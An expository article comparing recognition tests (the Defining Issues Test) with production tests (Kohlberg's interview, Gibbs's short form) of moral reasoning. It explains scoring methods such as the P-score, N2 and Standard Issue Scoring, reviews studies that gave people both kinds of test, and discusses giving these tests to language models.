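# Recognition and production tests of moral reasoning in people and language models

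## The two kinds of moral reasoning test

Moral reasoning is the thinking by which people decide what someone ought to do and justify that decision. Psychologists have measured it since the 1950s, mostly with short stories in which two obligations conflict. After the story, the respondent either explains a judgment in their own words or picks from a list of considerations that a researcher wrote. People usually look more advanced when they pick from the list. In the 2020s researchers began to give the same tests to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models won't necessarily show the same pattern.

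The best-known story concerns a man called Heinz, whose wife is dying of cancer. A druggist in their town has discovered a drug that might save her and charges $2,000 for a small dose, ten times what it costs him to make. Heinz can borrow only about half of that. The druggist won't lower the price or let him pay the rest later, so Heinz breaks into the store and steals the drug.

A researcher can follow this story with an open question, such as what Heinz should do and why. This is a production format, a test in which respondents state a judgment and their reasons in their own words. In a recognition format, respondents rate, rank or choose among moral considerations written by someone else. For example, the researcher might ask which of these matters most: whether Heinz would go to prison, whether a society can hold together if people break its laws for good reasons, or whether a right to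 life outranks a right to property. The format gap is the difference between a respondent's recognition score and production score, once both are on a comparable scale.

Recognition is generally easier than production. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999), in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, compare it to finding one's telephone number of ten years ago in a list of five, which is much easier than recalling it unaided. Recognition tests may overstate people's moral reasoning, because people can pick out arguments they could never have made. Or production tests may understate it, because they reward articulate people and miss what others understand but cannot put into words.

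### Kohlberg's six stages

Both kinds of test derive from the work of the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. His core sample was 72 Chicago boys aged 10, 13 and 16 (Crain, 1985, *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development*). Kohlberg sorted the boys' justifications into six stages, which he grouped into three levels. At the preconventional level, people judge right and wrong by punishment or personal advantage. At the conventional level, they speak as members of a family, community or nation. At the postconventional level, they appeal to principles for judging laws and customs themselves.

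| Stage | Level | What the justification appeals to | Sample justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preconventional | Obedience and punishment | Heinz should not steal, because he will be punished. |
| 2 | Preconventional | Self-interest and fair exchange | He should steal it, because his wife might return the favor some day. |
| 3 | Conventional | Good motives and close relationships | He should steal it, because no good husband would sit by and watch his wife die. |
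| 4 | Conventional | Law and social order | He should not steal, because if everyone broke the law for a good reason there would be chaos. |
| 5 | Postconventional | Basic rights and the social contract | He should steal it, because her right to live comes before property, though the judge should still uphold the law with a light sentence. |
| 6 | Postconventional | Universal principles of justice | He should steal it, because anyone who did not know whether they would be the druggist, Heinz or the wife would agree to put life first. |

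The first five justifications condense answers like those Crain reports, and the last applies Kohlberg's description of Stage 6. Few people ever gave Stage 6 answers consistently. Kohlberg also concluded that his dilemmas did not separate Stage 6 from Stage 5, and he dropped Stage 6 from the scoring manual, so Stage 5 is in effect the highest stage a person can reach in the interview.

Kohlberg held that people everywhere move through the stages in the same order without skipping any, and that each stage is a more adequate way of thinking than the one before. In the early follow-up studies, however, some participants seemed to skip a stage or slip back. In response, Kohlberg and his colleagues rewrote the manual using the interviews of seven boys from the original sample, then applied it to 51 others who had been interviewed repeatedly over 20 years. None of the 51 skipped a stage, and only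 about 6 percent showed signs of regressing. Testing the manual on different boys was a sensible precaution, but Kohlberg had rewritten it partly because people appeared to regress, so these results are not entirely neutral evidence that they don't.

### Content and structure

Kohlberg's scoring depends on distinguishing content, which is what a respondent chooses, from structure, which is how they justify it. A verdict on Heinz is content, so two respondents can disagree about it and still be at the same stage. A Stage 1 child usually condemns the theft, but a child who approves of it because Heinz "won't get punished" is also at Stage 1. People at different stages can also raise the same objection. A small child and a middle-aged adult may both say that stealing is against the law. If the child can add only that thieves go to jail, while the adult goes on to explain what laws do for a society,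 the child is at Stage 1 and the adult is at Stage 4.

In *Indoctrination Versus Relativity in Value Education*, a 1971 conference paper, Kohlberg described asking boys in a Taiwanese village whether a man should steal food for his starving wife. Many said yes, because if she died he would have to pay for an expensive funeral. In a village of the Atayal, an aboriginal people for whom funerals mattered less, boys said he should steal because he needed her to cook. Both groups reasoned from the man's own advantage, though their cultures led them to consider different benefits, and Kohlberg scored both answers at Stage 2.

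It is harder to say where content ends and structure begins. Kohlberg spent his last decade on a scoring system meant to remove as much content as possible, and it treated even the idea of law and order as a mixture of content and structure. James Rest, the psychologist who devised the main recognition test, thought such fine distinctions had little psychological meaning and that the kind of consideration a person raises is itself a sign of their level. Kohlberg complained that Rest's test hopelessly mixed content with structure. Because the two tests define a stage slightly differently, a person's scores on them may differ for a reason unrelated to whether the person picks an answer or explains one.

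### The main instruments

The Moral Judgment Interview (MJI) is Kohlberg's production test. An interviewer presents several dilemmas and probes each answer, asking for example whether Heinz violated the druggist's rights and what sentence a judge should give him. A trained scorer then matches the answers to examples in the manual. Elm and Weber point out in *Measuring Moral Judgment* (1994) that the questions are deliberately about what a person should do and are not meant to elicit predictions of what the respondent would do.

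Rest's Defining Issues Test (DIT), from the 1970s, is a recognition test. It has six dilemmas, three of them Kohlberg's, each with 12 considerations that the respondent rates for importance before ranking the top four. Its best-known result, the P-score, reflects how much weight those rankings give to Stage 5 and 6 items. The items are fragments of an argument phrased as questions, so that respondents have to fill in the meaning themselves. Even the Heinz story differs slightly from the interview version. In *The Defining Issues Test (DIT)*, Heinz has only begun "to think about breaking into" the store.

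The psychologist John Gibbs developed a written production test, the Sociomoral Reflection Measure (SRM). Its short form, the SRM-SF, replaces the dilemmas with brief questions, such as why it matters to keep a promise or save a life. The manual by Gibbs, Basinger and colleagues groups the answers into five areas: contract and truth, affiliation, life, property and law, and legal justice.

Gibbs also produced a multiple-choice counterpart, the Sociomoral Reflection Objective Measure (SROM), in which respondents choose among ready-made justifications. In *Assessing Moral Judgment Maturity using the Sociomoral Reflection Measure*, Brugman, Beerthuizen and colleagues (2021) introduced a multiple-choice version of the short form, with ten sets of questions, each about one value. Gibbs's measures are useful for studying the format gap because, unlike the MJI and DIT, the production and recognition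 versions come from one research group and one account of the stages.

### Objections to the stage scheme

Critics have argued that Kohlberg mistook one culture's outlook for the direction of human development. People in many isolated villages rarely score above Stage 3, while most urban middle-class adults in the United States reach Stage 4 and a few use some Stage 5 reasoning. Kohlberg replied that culture affects how fast and how far people move through the stages, but not their order. He suggested that people in a village where everyone knows everyone have little reason to think beyond Stage 3. Elm and Weber cite a 1985 review by John Snarey as substantial support for the claim of universality. That evidence is strongest for the lower and middle stages. There is little evidence that development leads to Stage 5 where hardly anyone reaches it, and Rest and colleagues retreated to treating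 similarity across cultures as an open empirical question.

Carol Gilligan, a psychologist, raised the objection about gender in 1982. *The moral justification scale* (2000) summarizes her as arguing that Kohlberg's theory ranks abstract principle highest and penalizes people who consider how a decision affects relationships. She called these the justice and care orientations, and thought care was more typical of women. The objection was stronger because Kohlberg had based his scheme on interviews with boys. Defenders of the theory usually reply with empirical studies. Elm and Weber list several, including a 1984 review by Lawrence Walker, that generally support applying the theory to both sexes. But equal average scores would show only that women don't score lower, not whether a scoring manual should rank an appeal to principle above an appeal to care.

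Another objection is that people may not reach moral judgments by reasoning at all. Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists hold that these judgments come largely from quick intuitions, in which case an interview may collect explanations that respondents put together afterward. Rest and colleagues accept much of this and use it to criticize the interview. They argue that people report the products of their thinking fairly well but not the process, and that a ranking task can reveal understanding that people don't put into words. They also noticed that Kohlberg's interviewees tended to sound like the philosopher John Rawls, whose theory of justice Kohlberg admired, and Gilligan's like feminists. Their argument defends the DIT well but the MJI poorly. It also depends on respondents understanding the considerations they rank highly, and Rest's own early experiments give some reason to doubt that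 they do. Adolescents in those experiments preferred the highest-stage argument they heard whether or not they fully understood it.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Development* describes philosophers' irritation at a psychology that seemed to validate Kant's ethics and disconfirm rivals such as utilitarianism. Rest and colleagues responded with a looser definition, under which postconventional thinking means appealing to shared ideals that are open to scrutiny. Conservatives, libertarians and communitarians can all meet it. Some suspicion is still reasonable because of how the scale was built. According to the Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *About the DIT*, professionals in political science and philosophy had the highest P-scores, and Rest used them to anchor the upper end. A high score therefore shows that someone favors the considerations those professionals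 favor. It doesn't show whether favoring them makes a person's morality better, but the stages can be used for measurement without settling that question.

### Reliability, validity and chance

A test is reliable if it gives consistent results. For an interview, the main concern is whether two people who score the same answers independently assign the same stage, which psychologists call interrater reliability. Scoring the DIT does not require this judgment, so its reliability depends on whether its items give results consistent with one another and whether a person who takes it twice scores about the same. Elm and Weber report reliabilities of 0.70 to 0.80 for the DIT, where 1 would be perfect consistency.

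A test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. The kind of validity most relevant here is predictive validity, which is how well a score predicts conduct measured outside the test. A reliable test can have no predictive validity. Kohlberg mentions a survey in which 75 percent of American adults said it was wrong for Heinz to steal, though most said they might do it themselves.

The random baseline is the average score of a respondent who answers by chance. On a recognition test, it can be well above zero. If three of the 12 considerations for a dilemma belong to Stage 5 or 6, random rankings will give those three a quarter of the available weight on average, for a P-score of 25. A production test has no such baseline, because random words would not form a justification at any stage and a scorer would have nothing to score. A low score therefore means something different on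 each kind of test.

### Language models as respondents

A language model is a program that repeatedly computes which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, which almost certainly includes discussions of Heinz. They usually then train it on human preferences. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, developers build a second model that predicts which answer people will prefer, and they adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings. This makes answers that strike people as thoughtful and considerate more likely, but it does not guarantee that the reasons in an answer about Heinz also govern what the model does when carrying out a task.

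Giving a model a recognition test is straightforward. Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test*, put each story and its 12 considerations into a prompt and had seven models rate and rank the considerations. Because a model may favor an item for its place in the list, they used 48 arrangements of every dilemma. They also wrote four new dilemmas to rule out answers absorbed from training text. For a production test, the researcher leaves out the list and asks the model what the character should do and why. A trained person with a manual may score the reply, but the scorer is often an LLM judge, a language model used to score another model's answers.

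People find it harder to compose an argument than to recognize one. Models produce fluent arguments easily and are rewarded for it in training, so they might show the same gap, no gap, or the opposite gap. This raises three questions: which of these patterns models show, whether recognition or production tests better predict conduct in people and in models, and how to score open answers so that a polished style isn't mistaken for a higher stage of moral reasoning.

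## How answers become scores

Rest's team decided which stage each DIT item belongs to before any respondent saw it, so scoring a completed test is arithmetic. An interview scorer has to work out the stage of whatever the respondent says. Rest, Thoma and colleagues (1997) recall in *Alchemy and Beyond* that Kohlberg, who was then revising his own laborious scoring system, compared their project to turning lead into gold. But according to Thoma (2023), Rest's group distilled the items from the answers of Kohlberg's interviewees.

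### The Defining Issues Test

For each dilemma, respondents first say that the character should act, that the character should not act, or that they can't decide. They then rate the 12 considerations on a five-step scale from "great" to "no" importance, and finally rank the four most important. Only this ranking counts toward the P-score. A Stage 5 or 6 consideration earns four points in first place, three in second, two in third and one in fourth. Other considerations earn nothing.

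Tanmay and colleagues illustrate the sum with a model that ranks items 12, 7, 3 and 9 from first to fourth. Only items 12 and 3 are postconventional. Item 12 earns four points and item 3 earns two, so the score for the dilemma is 10 × (4 + 2) = 60. Each dilemma has ten points to give out, and multiplying by ten turns them into a percentage. For the full test of six dilemmas, the formula is:

P = 100 × (points earned by Stage 5 and 6 items) ÷ 60

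The highest possible score is 95, because some dilemmas have fewer than four postconventional items. If a respondent leaves a rank blank, the scorer reduces the divisor accordingly. For example, if one story has no third rank, the divisor is 58.

The 4-3-2-1 weights are a convention. Rest and colleagues mention others, such as 7-6-4-1 or equal weights for all four places. In the example above, those would give scores of 61 and 50, respectively, instead of 60. If the two postconventional items had come third and fourth, the score would be 30 with the usual weights, 28 with 7-6-4-1, and still 50 with equal weights. To interpret a P-score of 60, a reader therefore needs to know the weights used and how other people scored on the same test.

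Someone could try to score high by choosing whatever sounds most philosophical. To catch this, Rest included items that sound lofty but mean nothing. An invented example is "whether the essence of a duty surpasses the limits of its own occasion." Elm and Weber note that the instructions warn respondents about such items. Researchers discard the answers of anyone who ranks too many of them highly. This works well against people who go by vocabulary alone, but less well against someone who has learned which arguments educated people approve of, because that person will skip the nonsense and pick the real Stage 5 item.

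The Center for the Study of Ethical Development also screens for other kinds of unreliable answers. It keeps a running total for random responding, missing data, failure to discriminate among the items, and approaching the test in an unintended way, and it discards any respondent whose total exceeds 200. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999) report in *DIT2* that their revised test, published that year with five dilemmas, discards fewer participants than the original.

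Some evidence suggests that high scorers understand what they pick. In one study, 140 students from junior high school to graduate school read paragraphs that each made a moral argument, then chose which of four sentences best gave its gist. Their scores on this task correlated with their P-scores at 0.67, where 1 would be a perfect match. Among 96 adults aged 25 to 28, who differed less from one another, the correlation was 0.34. But choosing the best of four sentences is also a recognition task, so someone could do well on both tests and still be unable to make the arguments unaided.

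### The N2 index

The P-score leaves out most of a respondent's answers. It uses none of the 72 ratings from a full test, and it is the same whether the items ranked below the postconventional ones belong to Stage 2 or Stage 4. Rest's team spent two decades looking for an index that used more of the data. One colleague, Jean Evens, used more than 58,000 completed tests to calculate statistical weights for the individual items and built dozens of indexes from them, all of which did worse than the P-score.

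A better idea came from dental students who had taken an ethics course. Afterward they gave more priority to Stage 5 and 6 items, which raised their P-scores, but they had also become firmer in rejecting items from Stages 2 and 3. The N2 index combines both changes. To the P-score it adds a measure of discrimination, which is how far apart a respondent rates the high and low items:

discrimination = (average rating of Stage 5–6 items − average rating of Stage 2–3 items) ÷ standard deviation of the respondent's ratings of all these items

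Dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of spread, means that people gain little by simply using the ends of the scale. Scorers multiply the discrimination figure by three, so that it varies about as much as the P-score, and add the two. They then rescale the sum to match the P-score's average and spread in a sample of 1,115 people.

Suppose two respondents rank the same items in the same order, so that both have a P-score of 60, and both rate the high items 4.5 out of 5 on average. The first rates the Stage 2 and 3 items 2 on average, and the second rates them 4. The first will normally have the higher N2, because the second rated nearly everything as important. Ratings of Stage 4 items don't enter either index.

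Rest and colleagues compared the two indexes on the studies that had established the DIT. N2 showed the effects of ethics teaching more clearly in all four teaching studies, and in a mixed sample of about 930 people its internal consistency was 0.83, against 0.78 for the P-score. Some of this advantage may be due to selection, because the team had already tried many indexes on the same data, and one of the four teaching studies was the dental study that had suggested N2. The two indexes correlate at about 0.95, so they usually rank people similarly. N2 did about as well as the P-score on measures of social behavior.

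### Standard Issue Scoring

Kohlberg's final method for scoring the interview is Standard Issue Scoring. Anne Colby and Kohlberg described its 17 steps in their 1987 manual, *The Measurement of Moral Judgment*. Scorers use the first six to break the interview into separate judgments, the next eight to match these with examples in the manual, and the last three to assign stages.

A scorer starts with the issues, which are the values that conflict in a dilemma. In the Heinz story, the issues are life and law. The scorer puts whatever a respondent says in favor of stealing the drug under life, and whatever they say against it under law. In another story, a father promises his son Joe that he can go to camp if he earns the money, then demands the money for himself. The issues in that story are contract and authority.

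Within each issue, the scorer picks out the interview judgments, which are claims about what someone should do together with the reasons for them. "He should steal it, because she is counting on him and a decent husband wouldn't let her down" can be scored, but "He should steal it" can't, because it gives no reason. The scorer notes which value the respondent appeals to and why they think it matters, then looks in the manual for the closest criterion judgment, a model answer with a stage attached. The answer about the decent husband would match an example at Stage 3. If the respondent had said only that life is important, the interviewer would need to ask why before anyone could assign a stage.

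The manual has 219 of these examples for the version of the interview that includes Heinz and Joe, according to the psychologist Theo Dawson in *The Genetic Epistemologist*, volume 29, number 4 (2001). Dawson points out that the examples are supposed to capture structure but consist of things that Kohlberg's interviewees said. Experienced scorers learn to look past the particular ideas in an answer to the perspective behind them, but they still decide by how well the answer resembles an example on the same issue. A sophisticated argument that none of the Chicago boys made is therefore harder to score.

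When the matching is complete, the scorer gives each issue a stage and combines the issues in two ways. The global stage is the stage the respondent used most, with a second one added if it accounts for at least a quarter of the scored material. A person can therefore be at Stage 3, Stage 4, or an intermediate step written 3/4. To get the weighted average, the scorer multiplies each stage by its share of the scored material, adds the results and multiplies the sum by 100, which gives a number from 100 to 500.

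Two respondents can have the same weighted average but different global stages. In an interview with six equally weighted issues, one respondent might be at Stage 3 on three issues and Stage 4 on the other three, for a weighted average of 350 and a global stage of 3/4. Another might be at Stage 3 on four issues, Stage 4 on one and Stage 5 on one. This respondent's average is also 350, but Stages 4 and 5 each account for less than a quarter of the material, so the global stage is 3. A reader who sees only the global stage won't know that this respondent made a Stage 5 argument.

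The published reliability figures are high. In their 1983 monograph on the Chicago sample, Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues reported correlations of 0.92 to 0.98 between independent scorers and 0.96 to 0.99 between two interviews with the same people a few weeks apart. Internal consistency was 0.92 to 0.96. Such correlations are easier to reach when respondents range from children to adults than in a group of similar people, because the scores are farther apart.

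Scorers who use the same manual can agree with each other and still put people at the wrong stage. *An analysis of adolescent male and female responses to Kohlberg's moral interview* (1996), a doctoral dissertation, applied both the 1979 and the 1987 editions of the manual to adolescents' answers. If two editions put the same answer at different stages, the difference comes entirely from the scoring.

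Dawson and her colleagues compared Standard Issue Scoring with a system with no moral content, which scores only how abstract the ideas in an answer are and how many of them it coordinates. Across 378 interviews, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.92 after correction for measurement error. Among 637 interviews, the systems agreed to within half a step for 84 to 89 percent of answers at the higher levels, but for only 50 to 61 percent at the lower ones. Dawson concludes that both systems largely measure the complexity of reasoning. If so, a respondent can get a high stage by organizing abstract ideas well, regardless of what part those ideas play in the respondent's moral life.

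The full procedure takes a lot of time and training. James Weber, who co-wrote *Measuring Moral Judgment*, shortened the matching steps and obtained scores that correlated highly with those from the long version. Weber also interviewed one group of managers aloud and gave a similar group the same kind of questions in writing, and found no difference in their stages. This is encouraging for scoring written answers, but it is a single comparison, and the written version still included the follow-up questions.

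### Gibbs's short form

The SRM-SF has 11 questions. A typical one asks how important it is to keep a promise to a friend. The respondent marks it as very important, important or not important, then writes why. Scorers use only the explanation. The manual by Gibbs and colleagues includes practice exercises with answer keys, so people can train themselves to use it.

Someone might write that you should keep a promise because otherwise your friend won't keep promises to you. This reasoning treats the promise as a simple exchange, which is Stage 2. Another person might say that friendship depends on trust, which is Stage 3, or that a society can't function unless people honor their commitments, which is Stage 4. When an answer contains several justifications, the scorer counts the highest. Answers between two stages get a score halfway between them.

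The overall score is the average for the questions with a scorable answer, multiplied by 100. Suppose a respondent gives five answers at Stage 3, three at 2.5 and two at 3.5, and writes "it just is" for the last question. The scorer leaves out that last answer. The other ten add up to 29.5, for an average of 2.95 and a score of 295, just short of Stage 3. At least seven answers must be scorable for the result to count.

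The scale stops at 400. Gibbs treats Stages 3 and 4 as mature moral judgment, and Kohlberg's postconventional level as philosophical reflection that some adults engage in rather than a further stage of ordinary development. A respondent who justifies every answer with a theory of rights therefore scores no higher than one who clearly explains what promises and laws do for a society.

### Lind's Moral Competence Test

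Georg Lind, a German psychologist, thought a measure of moral ability should show whether people can appreciate a good argument for the side they disagree with. His Moral Competence Test, previously called the Moral Judgment Test, presents two dilemmas. Respondents say what they think of the character's decision and then rate six arguments for it and six against it, from −4 to +4. Each set has one argument from each of Kohlberg's six stages.

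The score, called the C index, is the percentage of the variation in a person's ratings that follows the stage of the arguments:

C = 100 × (variation associated with the arguments' stage) ÷ (total variation in the ratings)

Someone who gives +3 to every argument on their own side and −3 to every argument on the other has a C index of 0, because their ratings depend only on which conclusion an argument supports. Someone who gives each stage the same rating on both sides, and in both dilemmas, has a C index of 100. The formula measures consistency regardless of which stages a person prefers, so someone who always preferred Stage 1 arguments to Stage 5 arguments would also have a C index of 100, though Lind's findings suggest such people are rare.

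A respondent can rank Stage 5 items at the top of a DIT dilemma because those items favor the conclusion they already hold. The P-score doesn't register this habit, but it would lower their score on Lind's test. Lind noticed in the 1970s that college students separate high-stage from low-stage items more sharply than high school students do, and Rest's team credits this observation as a source of N2. When they applied the C index to their own DIT data, however, it did no better than the P-score. Faiciuc (2023) compared Lind's test with the multiple-choice version of Gibbs's short form in three studies of impartial benevolence, or concern for others regardless of who they are. Scores on Gibbs's measure appeared to reflect this concern better. The two tests evidently measure somewhat different things, even though respondents choose or rate ready-made arguments on both.

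### Why a P-score is not a stage

| Measure | What enters the score | What the number is | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIT P-score | Top four ranks in each dilemma | Share of ranking weight on Stage 5 and 6 items | 0–95 |
| DIT N2 | Ranks and ratings | P-score combined with the distance between ratings of high and low items | Rescaled to resemble P |
| MJI global stage | Judgments matched to the manual | Most-used stage, sometimes with a second | 1–5, with intermediate steps |
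| MJI weighted average | Judgments matched to the manual | Average stage × 100 | 100–500 |
| SRM-SF | Highest justification for each question | Average stage × 100 | 100–400 |
| Lind's C index | Ratings of 24 arguments | Share of variation that follows stage | 0–100 |

A P-score is a proportion, while an interview score is a level, so people with the same P-score can differ in the average stage of their choices. For example, two people who each rank Stage 5 items first and third both have a P-score of 60, even if one puts Stage 2 items in the remaining places and the other puts Stage 4 items there. If the usual ranking points serve as weights, the average stage is 3.8 for the first person and 4.6 for the second. The difference is greatest at the bottom of the P-score scale. Someone who ranks only Stage 2 items and someone who ranks only Stage 4 items both have a P-score of 0, but interview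 answers of the same two kinds would be two stages apart. The Center for the Study of Ethical Development reports separate scores for personal interest and for maintaining norms, which recover some of this information.

The disagreement comes from Kohlberg's and Rest's different ideas of what a stage is. Kohlberg pictured development as a staircase, with a person on one step or moving to the next. Rest and colleagues prefer to compare it to overlapping waves, in which people have several ways of thinking available and gradually rely more on the advanced ones. On that view, it makes little sense to ask what stage a person is at, and it is natural to report a percentage instead. In practice the two approaches differ less, because Kohlberg's scorers also add up how much of an interview falls at each stage before they choose a label.

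Elm and Weber say that interview and ranking scores can't be compared directly, so a conversion table would not solve the problem. A person who reasons at Stage 4 in the interview may well give most of their ranking weight to Stage 5 items. Rest advised treating all results as specific to the method unless someone proved otherwise.

Researchers can make the scales look more alike by calculating the average stage of the items a respondent ranks, as in the example above. The result has the same units as an interview score, but it depends on which items were on the list. If six of a dilemma's items were from Stage 4 and the other six from Stage 5, even random rankings would average 4.5. Researchers can also express each score as its distance from a reference group's average. This shows whether a person stands higher among their peers on one test than on the other. But if everyone in the group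 takes both tests, the group's average is zero on each, so any general advantage for recognition disappears. A correlation doesn't detect this advantage either, because two tests can put people in the same order even if one places everyone a full stage higher.

### Scoring a long, fluent answer

Suppose a respondent writes four polished paragraphs about the Heinz dilemma, invoking the right to life, the social contract, the greatest good for the greatest number and respect for property, and concluding that Heinz should steal the drug and accept his punishment. Language models often write answers like this, as do some philosophy students.

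A researcher using the DIT would never see the essay, and so could not be swayed by its prose. The respondent would get credit for ranking the right items whether they could write four paragraphs or one sentence. But the rankings would not show how the respondent thinks these principles fit together, or what they would do when two of them conflict. The essay would not count in Lind's test either, but the ratings would show whether the respondent rates a strong argument for obeying the law as highly as an equally strong one for stealing.

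Gibbs's short form counts the highest justification a respondent gives, which favors people who write more. Someone who offers five reasons has five chances to reach Stage 4, and the weaker reasons don't lower the score. This rule makes sense for a hesitant teenager whose best thought comes last, but it works badly for someone who lists every consideration they know, because the score doesn't show which of them the person relies on. The four principles in the essay would also score no higher than a plain account of why societies need laws.

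Standard Issue Scoring offers the best protection against rewarding a principle that is merely named, since a strict scorer assigns no stage for it. "The social contract supports this" contains no reason, so the scorer should set it aside. If the respondent explains what people would agree to and why that binds Heinz, the explanation can match a Stage 5 example. But scorers judge each match separately, so the final average doesn't show whether the paragraph on property contradicts the paragraph on life, or whether deleting either one would change the conclusion. And if Dawson is right that interview stages mostly follow complexity, a well-organized essay with many abstractions will tend to score high even when its author hasn't weighed the competing claims. A live interviewer can test for this by asking why the right to life should outweigh the druggist's property, and then asking why again,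 but a scorer with only the finished essay has to guess how the respondent would have answered.

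## Studies that gave people both kinds of test

The Defining Issues Test (DIT) grew out of James Rest's doctoral research, published in 1973, on how well people understand moral arguments and which ones they prefer and produce. Rest showed participants statements typical of each of Kohlberg's stages and asked them to restate each one in their own words, to test comprehension, and to rate and rank the statements by how convincing they were. He then compared the results with the stages the same people used in a Kohlberg interview.

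Narvaez and Bock (2002), in *Moral Schemas and Tacit Judgement*, summarize what he found. People who understood the statements from one stage also understood those from every lower stage. They understood some statements above the stage they used most in the interview, but had more trouble the higher the stage. They were most convinced by the highest stage they could understand, and ranked the lower ones beneath it in order. For example, a teenager who usually talks about what a good husband would do (Stage 3) might correctly restate an argument about why a society needs laws (Stage 4), and prefer it to his own.

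That teenager can evidently put the Stage 4 argument into words, because he has just restated it. In the interview he either didn't think of it or didn't rely on it. Rest also found that people produced some reasoning of their own at the highest stage they understood. So the gap in his study is partly between what people usually say and the best argument they can follow. It would have been smaller if he had compared the best argument people understood with the best one they produced.

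Rest concluded that people first prefer arguments from a new stage, then become able to restate them, and finally use them unprompted. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that people prefer the highest stage they understand, because it implies that some people prefer arguments they can't yet restate. They may understand more than they can express, or the arguments may just sound impressive. Rest could not settle this with his new test, the DIT, because participants found restating arguments so burdensome that he dropped that task and used only the preference task.

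*Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task* (Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden, 2001) reviews several later experiments of this kind. Participants generally preferred reasoning above their own stage and rejected reasoning below it, but they could accurately paraphrase statements only up to one stage above their own. If that limit holds, someone who reasons at Stage 3 in an interview will not fully understand a Stage 5 argument, even if they rank it first on the DIT.

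### Interview scores and P-scores in the same people

Narvaez and Bock report that postconventional reasoning is widespread on the DIT, while the Moral Judgment Interview (MJI) yields little Stage 5 reasoning and almost no Stage 6. Rest and colleagues regard this as a serious problem for the interview, because Kohlberg defined his whole sequence by its final stage. A theory is hard to test if almost nobody reaches its last stages, but that difficulty is not evidence that the DIT correctly identifies postconventional thinkers.

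Stevens (1977), in *Moral Recognition Versus Spontaneous Production of Moral Reasoning*, gave both tests to 271 people aged 15 to 72 in and around Ottawa. They answered open questions about three of Kohlberg's dilemmas, then took the DIT a day later. A co-author of Kohlberg's scoring manual scored the open answers without knowing whose they were. The correlations below are the square roots of the shares of variance that Stevens reports.

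| Age | People | Average interview score | Average P-score | Correlation between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15–18 | 102 | 279 | 26 | 0.47 |
| 19–29 | 97 | 350 | 44 | 0.17 |
| 30–49 | 46 | 356 | 43 | 0.36 |
| 50–72 | 26 | 368 | 35 | 0.17 |
| All | 271 | 326 | 36 | 0.50 |

The average interview score was about a quarter of the way from Stage 3 to Stage 4, but the same people gave 36 percent of their ranking weight to items from Stages 5 and 6. This is the usual pattern. The P-scores are less impressive when compared with random ranking, which would average 25 on a dilemma with three postconventional items and 33 on one with four. The teenagers' average of 26 is no evidence that they favored postconventional items. They may have chosen carefully and preferred items from Stages 3 and 4, but the P-score would not distinguish that from guessing.

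The correlation of 0.50 for the whole sample comes largely from combining teenagers with adults, who scored higher on both tests. Within each age group, the correlation was lower. Among people in their twenties, P-scores accounted for only 3 percent of the variation in interview scores, a much weaker correlation than among teenagers. Their scores were also more spread out than the teenagers' on both tests, so the weaker correlation can't be explained by the tendency of correlations to shrink when scores vary little.

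The oldest group had the highest interview scores, about 0.7 standard deviations above the sample average, but its P-scores were slightly below average. This pattern would be odd if the DIT were just an easier version of the interview. But the group had only 26 people. Stevens also tested each person at only one age, so the difference could be due to generation instead of aging. Stevens concluded that the tests measure different things and that researchers should not use them interchangeably.

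### Tacit knowledge

Narvaez and Bock explain the gap by arguing that most moral knowledge is tacit, so people use it without being able to state it. They describe this knowledge as schemas, general patterns that people build from experience and apply automatically. Reading about Heinz activates whatever schemas a person has for marriage, theft, law and rights. Each DIT item gives a fragment of an argument, which readers can complete if they have the matching schema. Otherwise they will find the item empty or strange. In an interview, people get credit only for what they can explain. Narvaez and Bock compare people who know more than they can explain to a world-class athlete who fails as a youth coach. They say that training in moral philosophy develops the ability to explain moral judgments but that everyday life may not.

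They also use the zone of proximal development, the range between what a learner can do alone and what the learner can do with help. The DIT measures what people can do with help, because it gives them written text to react to, and the interview measures what they can do alone. On this view neither score is wrong, and researchers should ask people to think aloud when studying experts but use a recognition test to find out what guides most people's decisions.

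There is good evidence that tacit knowledge exists. Rest and colleagues cite an experiment in which people could tell which of two problems had a solution without being able to solve either. In another, researchers flashed irregular shapes too briefly for people to notice, and people later preferred those shapes to new ones without knowing why. In research more closely related to the DIT, Narvaez and colleagues found that people take longer to rate an item that does not fit the schema they are using.

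None of this shows that a person who ranks a Stage 5 item first has tacit knowledge of the social contract. In the experiment with shapes, people preferred some shapes only because they had seen them before, and someone who has heard about basic rights for years might prefer an item about basic rights for the same reason. Slow ratings don't rule this out, since people would also be slow to rate an unfamiliar phrase.

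### Whether the items supply the argument

Respondents may not think of an argument until they read it in the test. Thoma reports that the DIT's items come from Kohlberg's interviews, so a Stage 5 item is part of an argument that an unusually able interviewee came up with, while a DIT respondent only has to agree with it.

In Rest's comprehension task, a participant who restates a Stage 4 argument may have already held it tacitly or may have just learned it by reading the statement. Stevens gave everyone the open questions first so that the DIT could not suggest arguments to them. This protected the interview scores but meant that the study could not measure the effect of taking the DIT first. A researcher could measure it by giving half the participants the DIT before the interview. If those participants merely borrow arguments from the items, their interview scores should be higher on the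 dilemmas they have just read about but not on new ones.

Both explanations may be partly right. People learn many of their moral arguments from others, and someone who immediately sees why a new argument is strong must already understand much of what it depends on. The important practical difference is whether the person would think of the argument without anyone suggesting it.

### Lofty wording and elimination

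Respondents might also choose high-stage items because the wording sounds sophisticated. The DIT's meaningless items don't identify people who choose meaningful items for their impressive language.

Boom and colleagues tested this possibility more directly. They gave 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high school students sets of statements from Kohlberg's manual and asked them to sort each set from simplistic to wise, whether or not they agreed with the conclusion. One set gave reasons why Heinz should not steal the drug, and another gave reasons why he should. Each set had nine statements, one for each stage from 1 to 5 and one for each step in between. The researchers edited the statements in each set to similar lengths and checked that sentence complexity was not significantly related to stage.

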